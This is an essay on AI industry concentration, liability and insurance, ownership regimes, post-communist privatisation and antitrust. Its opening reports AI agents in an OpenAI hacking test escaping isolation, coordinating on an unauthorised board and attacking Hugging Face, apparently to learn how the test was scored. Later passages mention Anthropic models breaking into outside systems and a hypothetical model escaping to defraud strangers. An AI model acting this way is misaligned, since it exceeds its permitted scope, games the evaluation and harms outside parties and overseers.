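An OpenAI test led to an attack in July 2026 that harmed Hugging Face, a company outside the test. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could break into computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack between 11 and 13 July. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

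OpenAI had chosen how to run the test, but some of the harm fell on Hugging Face. Winter and Bullock expect markets to handle this kind of harm badly. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, which suggests that a visible failure can change a lab's behaviour without a new law. Investors' response is less encouraging. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, yet a few months later it raised a record sum from the public. It might have raised more without the incidents, but they evidently did not put many buyers off.

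### Liability and insurance

Outsiders can already sue under ordinary law for the harm they suffer. In the safeguard example, a lab that had to pay the full $10 billion would save $200 million a year by spending $50 million. It would therefore install the safeguard out of self-interest, and no official would have to know which safeguard worked best.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball described a case much like the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and started defrauding strangers, OpenAI could and probably should be liable. Even people who distrust lawsuits as a way to govern AI can accept this, because the developer controlled the model.

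Liability works less well for the largest harms. If an accident cost $1 trillion and the lab had $100 billion, the victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses, so the lab would have reason to count only a tenth of the risk. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested charging more for smaller accidents that show signs of greater danger. His formula for damages is

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

where H is the harm, M is a fixed extra amount, F is a number above 1, and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deceiving people and stealing property. With H at $10 million, M at $1 million, F at 2 and three signs present, the lab would owe 11 × 2³ = $88 million. A near miss would then be expensive enough to change a lab's behaviour while the lab could still pay. The difficulty is choosing M and F, which nobody can yet base on much experience.

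Insurance could spread the cost and reward caution. An insurer that expected a 3% yearly chance of a $10 billion claim would charge at least $300 million a year. If the safeguard reduced the chance to 1%, the premium could fall to $100 million. But insurers normally base prices on past losses, and frontier AI has a very short record. Ball also recalls that by the 1980s American courts had become so unpredictable that some makers of vaccines and aircraft could not afford insurance or could not get it at all. Anthropic warned in its listing documents that a catastrophic AI incident might be uninsurable.

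In 1957, Congress addressed a similar problem in the nuclear industry by limiting private operators' liability and promising public money for part of the damage that exceeded their insurance. Private ownership of nuclear plants survived, but it depended on a law written for that industry. Liability and insurance could support private ownership of AI in the same way, though probably not in a market without rules.

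### Private regulators

Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to deal with customers who misuse a model. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he argues that AI is a similar general-purpose technology. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the government's compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

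One weakness of the comparison with telephones is that a lab running its own model can monitor requests and refuse some of them, while a phone company does not listen to calls for signs of fraud. Ball includes such monitoring among the safeguards he wants. Labs' ability to monitor and refuse requests is a reason to hold them responsible for at least some misuse.

His alternative is a market in regulation, an idea he takes largely from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of them and submit to an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer over harm caused by its customers' misuse, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable if its model escaped and harmed someone.

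The private bodies would compete on cost and on the quality of their methods. Developers might all choose the most lenient one. To deter this, Ball would let the commission cancel a negligent body's licence, which would remove the legal protection from every developer that used it. A careful lab would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients.

This threat may work less well in a concentrated industry. If five labs shared three regulators, a regulator could easily lose half its income when one client left. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because securities issuers paid for the ratings. The commission might also hesitate to cancel a licence, because doing so could expose two or three of the country's most important labs to lawsuits at once. The proposal would probably be more robust with many medium-sized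 developers, although Ball designed it for the frontier.

A second problem is that labs would join only if they feared lawsuits. If courts were lenient, labs would gain little from the protection and might not accept the audits. Ball's scheme therefore needs a credible threat of liability as well as a statute, a public commission and people competent enough to oversee the private bodies. It would preserve private ownership and reduce the role of officials, but the market would still have rules.

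### How close Bostrom's model is to the present

Bostrom's open global investment model also preserves private ownership. He argued in 2025 that the status quo already "roughly approximates" the model, and the listings of Anthropic and SpaceX have since brought it closer. The model would create what he calls a dual veto, in which a project could go ahead only if both the company and its host government were willing, whereas a nationalised project would need only the government's agreement.

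The model still lacks a way to assure investors that the government will not seize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Such promises are hard to believe, since a later Congress can repeal an ordinary law. Bostrom suggests keeping some data centres abroad, or designing data centres to run only while enough foreign governments keep sending a coded signal. The second idea seems politically unlikely because it would let foreign governments shut down American infrastructure, and a president who wants the United States to lead the world in AI would have little reason to accept that.

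The model also allows control to be distributed differently from ownership. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If a company issued 900 million shares of the first class, 99 million of the second and 1 million of the third, the third class would receive 0.1% of the profits but hold about 35% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both ownership and control to be spread widely, but the basic model does not ensure this.

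Bostrom defends the fairness of the open investment model with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the world's people share an asset equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which would make open investment somewhat less unequal than such a project.

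This works better for profits than for power. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If the remaining votes were spread as unequally as the world's shares, with a coefficient of 0.91, the coefficient for all votes would be about

0.501 + 0.499 × 0.91 ≈ 0.955.

Control of Anthropic would then be almost as unequal, by Bostrom's measure, as control of his American project. He says his figure for that project is optimistic because it assumes every American has equal influence. Even so, the model's advantage over nationalisation depends heavily on voting rules that the largest listed lab has not adopted.

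Another objection concerns who deserves the money. Wide share ownership would still leave founders and early investors with enormous fortunes, and some critics think they have made a catastrophe more likely by speeding up AI. Rewarding them could also encourage others to take similar risks. Governments could tax their gains under the model in the ordinary way but not confiscate them, and most of the tax would go to the host country. Bostrom usually replies by asking what the realistic alternative is. That reply is reasonable when the alternative is a national project, but less convincing when it is a similar model with higher taxes and fewer special votes.

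The fairness objection could become a practical one. Bostrom warns that the public may resent a company in which it has no stake, and thinks AI firms may be easier political targets than defence contractors because they create few jobs relative to their value. If enough voters thought the founders' wealth was illegitimate, a promise not to seize the company would be hard to keep.

### The alternatives

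**Regulated utilities.** Officials commonly allow a privately owned utility to collect

revenue = running costs + depreciation + permitted return × capital.

ALab with $10 billion in annual running costs and $50 billion of chips might be permitted a return of 8%. If its chips last five years, it may collect $24 billion a year: $10 billion for running costs, $10 billion for depreciation and $4 billion for the return. If they last three, depreciation rises to $16.7 billion and the total to $30.7 billion. The regulator would have to settle the dispute about the useful life of chips before it could set a price, and an error could cost customers billions. Price regulation suits a product that changes slowly, such as electricity, much better than one that may be obsolete within months. Utility-style duties, such as serving all customers on equal terms, would be easier to introduce.

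**Partial state control.** The American government has a great deal of control over defence companies without owning them. Bostrom notes that it is their main customer, grants security clearances, places its own staff in factories, restricts foreign investment and can order companies to put its contracts first. It could use many of the same powers on AI labs, probably without much new legislation. But AI labs have many other customers, so the government would have less influence as a buyer. Investors might also fear that control would gradually turn into seizure. According to the forum post on government control, fewer independent projects would mean fewer chances of an accident but could put great power in the wrong hands.

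**A national project.** A government could instead buy the leading labs or build its own. Anthropic alone would cost more than $1 trillion at its listing price. Building a lab would avoid that cost, but the government would need its own chips, power and researchers while private labs kept advancing. A national project would not guarantee democratic control either. Harry Truman was vice president during the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but he did not learn of it until he became president.

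*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) considers giving a single international body a monopoly on the most advanced AI. The idea resembles the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American plan of 1946 to put all uranium and thorium, including the mines, under international control. For AI, the body might control the supply of advanced chips. Because countries would lack the means to build the most advanced systems without the body, it would need fewer intrusive inspections than a treaty limiting each country's training runs.

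The 1946 plan failed, and the obstacles are at least as serious now. States would worry that a rival might cheat or gain control of the body. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They do not count the Biological Weapons Convention, because the great powers already had nuclear weapons and the treaty did not provide for verification. They think it is too early to say whether a monopoly is more feasible than the other international options, but AI might move towards monopoly by itself if economies of scale keep growing.

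A milder international option would resemble Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which member countries held shares and voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Intelsat paid its members a return, which made it easier to join than a purely political body. The Soviet Union and its allies still built a competing system.

| Regime | Owner | Who can block a project | What must exist first | Cost of getting there |
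|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Investors worldwide | The company or the host government | Listed labs and a believable promise not to seize them | Fairly low, but higher if votes are to be spread widely |
| Regulated utilities | Private shareholders | The company or a public commission | Officials who can set prices and standards | High for price control, lower for equal access |
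| Partial state control | Private shareholders | Mainly the government | Security laws and expert officials | Low at first, rising if investors fear seizure |
| National project | One state | That state | Public money, chips, staff and secure sites | Very high, over $1 trillion to buy Anthropic alone |
| International monopoly | An international body | Its members, under agreed rules | Agreement between the great powers and control of chips | Probably the highest, including lost sovereignty |

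The first three regimes keep private owners and are the easiest to reach from the current system. Industry concentration helps explain this, because a government that can work through a few existing companies has less reason to pay for replacements.

### What the premise excludes

Private ownership under ordinary law is not ruled out at any of the three strengths. It already exists, it can continue without a new institution, and the regimes most similar to it are the easiest of these to adopt. A government could still choose to end it after a disaster or during a crisis with China, but the market outcome would have been available until then.

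A rule-free market is unlikely. Restoring one would mean repealing laws in Europe, China and several American states, then resisting demands for new ones after each serious incident. The obstacles to repeal would be mostly political, and governments have already shown that they can withdraw or block AI rules. Market structure has little to do with these obstacles, so they are weak support for the premise that a purely market outcome is ruled out.

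Concentration matters most for an open market. Entering at the frontier would cost billions of dollars a year, and few newcomers are likely to manage it soon. The premise that a purely market outcome is ruled out is therefore plausible if it means that an open frontier is costly and unlikely in the next few years. It is false for models slightly behind the frontier, where customers already have many suppliers.

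A stricter reading would require private owners, open entry and no AI-specific rules all at once. These conditions may conflict, since Hamlin warned that measures can be feasible separately but not together. For example, customers might be able to switch suppliers only if an AI-specific law made companies let them take their data with them. The combination is less likely than any of its parts, but the present concentration of the industry is not enough to show that it is impossible. That would require an argument that no investor, new technology or change in ordinary competition law could open the frontier to new companies.

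## The comparison with economic transitions

The planned economies of the Soviet bloc were far more concentrated than the AI industry is now. The state owned nearly every factory, and planners decided what each one made, who received it and at what price. By 2000 most of these countries had market prices and largely private economies. By then their fortunes differed widely. Hoff and Stiglitz (2004) give these figures in *After the Big Bang?*:

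| Country | Output in 2000 as a share of 1989 | Firms that did not trust the legal system to uphold their rights, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 127% | 25% |
| Hungary | 104% | 29% |
| Czech Republic | 98% | 55% |
| Estonia | 83% | 23% |
| Russia | 63% | 73% |
| Moldova | 33% | 74% |

### From plan to market

Reformers mostly agreed that they had to free prices and foreign trade, bring down inflation, privatise state firms, and write the laws that markets need. Output fell almost everywhere at first. An IMF brief attributes part of the fall to disorganisation, as factories lost their suppliers when central planning collapsed. The IMF (1999) found that by the end of the decade, Central Europe and the Baltic states were growing steadily at over 4% a year, while most of the former Soviet Union had made much less progress.

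The main dispute was about speed. Supporters of a "Big Bang", or shock therapy, wanted to privatise as quickly as possible. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that private owners would then lobby the government for laws to protect their property, so the institutions could come after privatisation. Gradualists thought that markets without working courts and banks would reward theft, and that firms needed time to adapt. The American Prospect's *Beyond Shock Therapy* (1993) pointed to East Germany, the most advanced of the planned economies. East German firms had no protection once the border with West Germany opened, and by 1992 between 2 and 4 million of the country's 16 million people were out of work or on involuntary short time.

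The results don't clearly favour either side. Poland was the most celebrated rapid reformer, and its economy did best. It freed most prices in January 1990 but took years to privatise its large firms. Russia had turned 70% of its industry into joint-stock companies by July 1994, and its economy shrank by more than a third. Aslund (1996) defines a radical reformer as a country that attempts as much as its initial conditions allow, so two countries can be equally radical even if they do quite different things.

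Gradualists could also cite China and Vietnam. De Melo, Denizer and colleagues noted in *Circumstance and choice* that both countries kept inflation under control and grew fast throughout. However, about 70% of Chinese workers were farmers when reform began in 1978, so China had much less heavy industry to restructure than Russia. Havrylyshyn's *Recovery and Growth in Transition* (2001) reviewed a decade of studies and found agreement on the core policies but considerable disagreement about their order.

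### How communism ended and who got the factories

The sociologist David Stark compared the first privatisation programmes of four countries in *Path Dependence and Privatization Strategies in East Central Europe* (1992, also printed in Schönfeld's 1993 volume *Transformation der Wirtschaftssysteme in Ostmitteleuropa*). He asked how each government valued its firms, who could acquire them, and whether buyers needed money or could use positions they already held.

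A single agency, the Treuhandanstalt, took over East Germany's firms and decided which to close and which to sell. By May 1991 it had privatised 1,670 of about 7,000 firms, and 90% of those privatised went to West Germans, mainly companies. Hungary let ownership emerge from bargaining, in which managers and others could use their posts to gain control. Unlike Germany and Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia planned to give ordinary citizens a share through vouchers.

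Stark traces these differences to how each country left communism. The link is clearest for East Germany, which joined a rich neighbour that could fund and staff a powerful agency. In Poland, the government had negotiated with the Solidarity trade union. In Hungary, the communists had agreed to free elections, and in Czechoslovakia they had given up power within weeks of mass protests. Stark considers it naive to expect any of these countries to build capitalism from a blueprint, because reformers had to work with the institutions communism left behind.

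Stark argues that the path a country takes matters as well as where it starts, and he rejects the idea that its destination could be calculated from its initial direction. If he is right, a few months of political events led similar economies to adopt different forms of ownership. The evidence is suggestive at best, since he compared only four countries, with one outcome and about a year of policy for each. Hungary had also experimented with market reforms under communism, and those experiments could explain its approach just as well as its elections could.

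### Early winners who stopped halfway

In *Winners Take All*, Hellman (1998) found that the more serious opposition to economic reform came from people who had already gained from it. Many economists had expected the people hurt by reform to stop it. In their J-curve account, living standards fall before they rise, so voters punish the reformers before the benefits arrive. Governments would therefore need protection from the public for the first few years.

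Suppose a government opens foreign trade but keeps the domestic price of oil at $5 a barrel. A manager who buys a million barrels at that price and sells them abroad for $20 each makes $15 million. If the government then lets the domestic price rise to $18, the manager's gain falls to $2 million, so the manager has good reason to support the first reform and fight the second. Hellman describes the same behaviour among bankers who profited from distorted financial markets, and among local officials who kept new firms out to protect monopolies they shared in. Most of these people wanted reform to stop at the point where they profited most, rather than a return to communism.

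To test this, Hellman sorted the countries into four groups, using a World Bank index of how far they had freed prices, trade and entry by private firms. He then compared the groups' losses in output and changes in inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient.

| Group | Average fall in output, 1989 to 1993–94 | Average rise in the Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced reformers | 19% | 18% |
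| High intermediate | 35% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 43% | 53% |
| Slow reformers | 28% | 30% |

The countries in the middle did worst on both measures. In Russia, the richest fifth of the population increased its share of income by 20 percentage points. The J-curve's political predictions were also poor. Voters removed reform governments in six of the eleven most reformed countries, while the leaders who were safest in office had usually reformed least. But by the end of 1994, only two of those six countries had reversed any reform on the index, and both reversals were small.

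Hellman acknowledges that these comparisons cannot prove cause. Countries that stopped halfway may have had worse prospects to begin with, because they were farther from Western markets or had spent longer under communism. His account of the winners' motives is convincing partly because it doesn't depend on the averages. Russia is the clearest example of what those motives could lead to.

### Russia's loans for shares

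By 1995 mass privatisation was unpopular in Russia, the government was short of money, and President Boris Yeltsin seemed likely to lose the 1996 election. A group of bankers offered to lend the government money, with shares in some of the country's most valuable companies as security. If the government did not repay the loans by September 1996, the banks could sell the shares. It did not repay them, and the banks generally sold the shares to companies connected to the banks themselves.

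The bidding for the right to make these loans was hardly competitive. Oneximbank organised the auction for 38% of Norilsk Nickel, the world's largest nickel producer. It disqualified a rival offer of $355 million and won with $170.1 million, just above the starting price of $170 million.

Hoff and Stiglitz describe the programme as an exchange in which a few businessmen received assets worth billions, very cheaply, for helping to re-elect Yeltsin. The banks needed Yeltsin to win because they could not sell the shares until after the election, and a communist president might have cancelled the deal. Some of the businessmen had made their first fortunes from the distortions Hellman describes, and they used that wealth to influence the next stage of reform.

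Several of the new owners later invested in their companies and raised production, but the scheme did not settle ownership for good. In 2003 the state arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, whose bank had acquired the oil company Yukos through the scheme, and a state-owned company ended up with Yukos's main oilfields. The state could remove early winners, but doing so did not produce an open market.

### Why new owners may not want the rule of law

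Shleifer and Vishny assumed that owners would want secure property. Hoff and Stiglitz built a model to show why owners might not ask for it. In their model, each owner can either invest in a firm or strip it by selling its assets and moving the money somewhere safe. Investment pays well only if courts enforce contracts and protect property. An owner who is stripping a firm has little use for such courts, and may even fear them.

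A simplified version of the model works as follows. Investing earns an owner 1 if the country establishes the rule of law and 0.25 if it doesn't. Owners differ in how much they could make by stripping, with their gains spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rule of law has a 90% chance if most owners support it and a 10% chance otherwise. If owners expect most others to support it,

expected return to investing = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925

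and only the 7.5% of owners who could make more than that will strip. If they expect most others to oppose it,

expected return to investing = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325

and 67.5% will strip. Both expectations turn out to be correct. The same country, with the same owners, can therefore settle into either of two equilibria, states that nobody has a reason to leave alone. No owner could make more by stripping than by investing under a guaranteed rule of law, yet the bad equilibrium survives because each owner's choice has almost no effect on what the others do.

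Hoff and Stiglitz's own numerical example is more pessimistic. The returns are the same, but the chance of the rule of law is (1 − x)², where x is the share of owners who strip assets. If nobody strips, nobody wants to start, but this good outcome will not last. If 10% begin stripping for any reason, the chance of the rule of law falls to 81%, and 14% of owners then find stripping worthwhile. The share who strip rises to 20%, then 27%, and keeps rising until it reaches two-thirds, when the rule of law has one chance in nine.

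They argue that several features of Russia made asset stripping more attractive. Owners could easily move money abroad, where foreign courts protected it, and oil and metals are easier to carry off than the value of a working factory. Capital flight averaged about 5% of national income a year from 1995 to 2001. The order of reforms also mattered. Russia adopted laws to protect shareholders only in 1995–96, after most of industry had changed hands, and barely enforced them.

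The model shows that privatisation can fail to create support for the rule of law, but it doesn't establish that this is why it failed in Russia. Hoff and Stiglitz concede that their evidence on natural resources covers too few countries, only 14. Shleifer and Daniel Treisman replied to critics of Russia that weak investor protection was typical of middle-income democracies. The survey figures show that Russian firms trusted the law much less than Polish firms did, but comparing Russia with Brazil or Mexico would be a better test of Shleifer and Treisman's claim.

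### Starting conditions and policy

In *Circumstance and Choice*, de Melo, Denizer and colleagues (2001) tried to separate the effects of initial conditions from those of policy in 28 transition economies in Europe, the former Soviet Union and East Asia. They analysed initial conditions, political change, reform and economic performance together. Initial conditions explained most of the differences in inflation, while economic liberalisation was the most important factor behind the differences in growth.

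This is a good reason to doubt that a starting structure fixes a single outcome, but it is weaker than it looks because countries didn't choose their policies at random. Suppose that initial conditions directly explain 40% of the differences in growth and policy explains the other 60%, but that half of the variation in policy itself comes from initial conditions. Initial conditions would then account for 70% of the differences, directly or through policy. These percentages are only illustrative, but the problem is real, because a country next to Germany had both an easier start and more reason to liberalise.

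Chance also played a part. Wyplosz (1999) thought the contrasting results unsurprising given different paths and objectives, political conditions and the "usual dose of historical randomness". The safest inference about AI is that a common structure can make some outcomes much harder to reach in one country than in another without ruling them out.

### What carries over to AI

Hellman's mechanism applies fairly easily to AI, because it depends on who gains from a reform, not on whether the reform replaces central planning. A large lab might support rules that reassure its customers and discourage new competitors, then oppose further rules that would let customers leave or give rivals access to compute.

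Labs have the advantage in such a dispute because each has far more at stake than any user. Suppose a rule that made switching easy would cost five labs $4 billion a year and save 100 million users $10 billion. The rule is clearly worth having, but each lab would lose $800 million and each user would gain $100. The labs would therefore hire lobbyists to oppose the rule, and hardly any users would write in to support it.

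The labs' requests for tighter rules in 2026 neither refute nor confirm this. Hellman's winners also supported reform until it threatened their own income. The labs' response to measures that would take away their advantages, such as a duty to let business customers move an AI system's accumulated memory to a competitor, would be more informative. Compulsory testing and a speed limit on self-improving AI would also restrict the labs themselves, so their support for those measures is also somewhat informative.

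Order could matter for the same reason. Russia transferred the property first and promised the protections later, by which time the owners could resist them. If Congress gave the labs an antitrust exemption this year and planned to write rules on access and switching in a few years, it would give away its best means of persuading them to accept those rules. Putting both in one law would avoid the problem, as would an exemption that expired unless Congress renewed it. The same applies to anything else the labs want from governments, such as land, grid connections or defence contracts. This advice rests more on Russia's experience and common sense than on statistics, because the studies in Havrylyshyn's review agreed so little about sequence.

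Hoff and Stiglitz's model is harder to apply to AI, because labs are investing enormous sums rather than stripping assets. The nearest equivalent is probably a race in which a lab that expects no binding rules cuts corners on safety to get ahead, and would then be hurt by such rules. A lab that expects strict rules might instead invest in safety and want its competitors to face the same costs. Expectations could therefore sustain either strong or weak regulation, and early credible enforcement would help both directly and by changing what labs expect. There is little direct evidence yet that labs behave this way.

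### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difference is that the frontier labs are already private. Post-communist governments had to decide who would own the factories, which gave them a choice, though some chose badly. A government that wanted to change who owns the AI labs would have to buy them or take them from their owners. This strengthens the claim of lock-in. So does the way the labs' founders became rich, because people who built companies can defend their wealth more easily than people who bought state assets at rigged auctions. But people who build companies also have more to gain from secure property and enforceable contracts than asset strippers do, so AI's early winners may be less hostile to good law than Russia's were.

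Reformers in Warsaw and Prague could point to West Germany or Sweden as rough models of what they wanted. Stark doubted that anyone could copy those institutions, but they existed and worked. Nobody has yet governed frontier AI successfully for long, so opponents of the present arrangement disagree about what should replace it. That disagreement strengthens lock-in, because existing arrangements tend to survive when their opponents cannot agree on an alternative.

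Several post-communist countries also had an outside reason to finish their reforms. The European Union required applicants to adopt its laws before they could join, and eight of these countries joined in 2004. The promise of membership gave politicians a reason to resist the demands of early winners. No organisation can offer the United States or China a comparable reward for completing their AI rules. The EU can require labs that sell in Europe to follow its AI Act, but losing some sales is a much smaller threat than exclusion from the Union was to Poland. The lack of a comparable outside incentive therefore also strengthens the claim.

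The short life of AI's physical assets, by contrast, weakens lock-in, at least for individual companies. A nickel mine or an oilfield can keep its owner rich for decades, while chips lose their value within a few years and the frontier keeps moving. An AI lab that stopped investing would soon have little left to protect. The effect is smaller for the leading group, which can use this year's revenue to buy next year's chips.

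Borders complicate AI reform in a way that post-communist governments rarely faced. Poland could restructure a steelworks by passing a law, but the AI supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so no single government can reorganise all of it. This strengthens lock-in by making the present structure harder to change deliberately. It also makes the structure more fragile, because a war or an export ban in one country could disrupt plans in all the others.

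De Melo and colleagues could compare 28 countries, but there is only one global AI industry. This difference affects the evidence about lock-in more than the process itself. Researchers can compare how Europe, China and the American states regulate AI, though all of them deal with many of the same companies and chips. Without other industries that started from the same position, nobody can estimate how often such a start leads to permanent concentration. This weakens confident claims of lock-in as much as confident claims that the market will correct itself.

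Finally, AI may change the ability to govern. Ádám argues in *The power of path dependence?* that the quality of the state shaped the transitions in East Central Europe and that the transitions changed the state in turn. AI could make this feedback much stronger. Regulators with capable AI systems might audit companies faster and more cheaply than human inspectors can, which would weaken lock-in. Lock-in would grow stronger if regulators had to rent those systems from the companies they were auditing, or if AI let rulers enforce existing institutions with far less human cooperation. Whether AI will weaken or strengthen lock-in is impossible to predict without knowing who will control the systems.

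### The Black Death and the computer age

Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for his worst scenario is what colonialism did to indigenous societies, whose cultures and ways of living collapsed when a more powerful technology arrived. This comparison is about the people AI might displace, and is less useful for understanding the structure of an industry.

In their Lawfare essay *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) treat AI as a critical juncture and use the Black Death as an earlier example, which they take from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The plague killed 30–50% of Europe's population in the 1300s, and the shortage of workers pushed wages up. A small difference between the institutions of Eastern and Western Europe then became a large one. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger there,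 while workers' new bargaining power in Western Europe helped to weaken feudalism.

Nagar and Eaves expect AI to make countries' institutions diverge in a similar way. Law changes slowly, so old laws shape how each country first responds. American social media platforms, for instance, initially removed deepfakes that people reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because only copyright law gave them a strong reason to act. Countries also differ in their access to AI and in what their officials think it will do. The United Arab Emirates has spent heavily on chips, while the United Kingdom built an institute to test AI for dangers. They propose that, in general, institutions will diverge more if AI advances faster and if fewer places control it.

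They predict that the same shock can support opposite institutions in different countries, as it did after the plague. This fits badly with the idea that concentration pushes every country towards the same regime. But a country without chips or labs may have fewer options in practice than in law. Serfdom in much of Eastern Europe hardened mainly from the late fifteenth century, more than a hundred years after the plague, so other causes must have contributed. The plague also made workers scarce, whereas AI could make many kinds of labour abundant. If bargaining power decided the outcome in the 1300s, AI might leave workers in a position closer to that of Eastern serfs than Western labourers.

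The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that centralised systems are good at catching up, because they can put resources into methods that already work, but bad at exploring, because nobody knows in advance which experiments deserve the money. His example is the Soviet Union, which put the first satellite into orbit but then failed to benefit from computers, although it built a town near Moscow to rival Silicon Valley. Officials in Moscow directed the research there, while inventors in California moved between start-ups and tried many ideas at once.

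Private coordination had similar limits in Japan. By 1980 its car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, largely because of close ties between manufacturers and suppliers. Those ties were less useful when the profits moved to software, where new companies mattered more. Frey gives some of the credit for what happened next to American antitrust policy, which pressed IBM to sell its software separately from its hardware and broke up the telephone company AT&T before the commercial internet took off. He fears that both China and the United States are now moving towards central control or monopoly. For the United States, he cites research by Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, who blame rising concentration more on lobbying by established firms than on economies of scale.

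Part of Frey's case about AI has dated quickly. He noted that language models had grown 10,000-fold in five years and still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first version. A handful of very large companies made that progress, so concentration has not stopped discovery so far. But those companies competed fiercely, so their situation is closer to Frey's example of Silicon Valley than to his example of Moscow.

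Frey's argument gives governments a reason to keep the field open, but it doesn't imply that a closed field would open by itself. Soviet growth slowed markedly in the 1970s, but central planning lasted until about 1990.

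## What could undo a lock-in, and whether advanced AI would prevent it

Concentrated industries have opened up before. Courts have broken up companies, governments have funded rivals, inventions have made expensive equipment unnecessary, and financial crashes have ruined owners. Any of these could happen to frontier AI, though some take longer than the lifespan of a chip generation, and a crash could leave the industry more concentrated. A more distant worry is that very capable AI would let whoever controls it block all such changes.

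### Antitrust and the AT&T break-up

In the 1970s AT&T provided most American telephone service. It owned local networks, the main long-distance network, an equipment maker and a research laboratory. Rivals such as MCI could carry long-distance calls more cheaply, but they needed AT&T's local lines to reach customers. The Justice Department sued in November 1974, accusing AT&T of using those lines to hold competitors back. The two sides settled in January 1982, and two years later AT&T gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies.

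The break-up separated long-distance service, where competition was possible, from local service, which looked like a natural monopoly. The regional companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 55% in 1994. Local service stayed a monopoly in most places, and later mergers undid part of the change. SBC, one of the seven regional companies, bought two of the others, then bought AT&T and took its name, and later bought a third regional company.

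The closest equivalent in AI would be to separate cloud computing from model development. A court could make Google sell its lab, or stop cloud companies from owning shares in labs they supply. Suppliers would then have less reason to favour one lab over another, but the number of cloud companies would not increase. MCI had a working network and mainly needed a fair connection, whereas a small lab with fair access to Google's data centres would still have to find billions of dollars to rent them.

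The AT&T case took nine years from lawsuit to break-up. Over a period that long, nearly all the AI chips in use at the start would become obsolete. Recent cases have been only slightly faster. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and in September 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 and lost in November 2025, because the judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly now that it competed with TikTok. Both outcomes are some evidence that a market can change before a court acts, and that a case can fail as a result.

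Current antitrust inquiries mostly concern how companies sell AI, not who owns the computing power. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes American, European and British investigations into AI bundling, or selling an AI product together with one that customers already need. In December 2025, for example, the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. Such cases could keep the market for AI products open, where lock-in has barely begun.

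An American break-up looks unlikely for now. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that the antitrust agencies still favour negotiated settlements and quicker merger reviews. *Paving the way for job losses* (MacFarlane, 2026) describes a report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee that counts 30 mergers worth over $10 billion each in 2025, more than in any year from 2022 to 2024. The Democrats' report is partisan, and its count does not show that regulators should have blocked any of the mergers, but it fits Skadden's account.

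### Public compute and state-backed rivals

A government can leave the existing companies alone and offer an alternative. The United States began a small version in 2024 with the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power. The task force that designed the programme had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. If all of that went on chips at $2 an hour, it would rent

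$2.6 billion ÷ 6 ÷ (8,760 hours × $2) ≈ 25,000 chips,

or about 1.4% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. This is enough to help universities study AI, but far too little to train a competitor to the leading models.

*After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, suggests a cheaper way to create a public cloud. If a crash left data centres without paying customers, Congress could buy them and fund research that companies had abandoned. A purchase might take months, whereas a new site can wait years for power. The buildings and grid connections would last, but the chips would already be ageing, and Congress would have to keep paying to replace them.

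States can also back a commercial rival. Airbus is probably the best precedent. European governments set it up in 1970 and lent it money to develop aircraft. Its first airliner entered service in 1974, but it took until 2003, 33 years after its founding, to deliver more aircraft than Boeing. State support created a lasting competitor in an industry with enormous fixed costs, but the market for large airliners is now a duopoly.

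In a post on a scenario for Europe in 2031, the Substack writer frederike points out that Europe starts behind in AI on electricity costs, grid access and permits. To attract data-centre builders, European governments would have to offer tax breaks, looser environmental rules or guaranteed power, as American states already do. If American cloud companies accepted those offers, more of the world's compute would be in Europe, but its ownership would not change.

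### Cheaper methods

A technical discovery could undo a lock-in faster than any government could. Under the trend described earlier, better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, which cuts it to a tenth in about 27 months. Kshirsagar (2025), in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, writes that companies are working on software that could sharply reduce the hardware they need.

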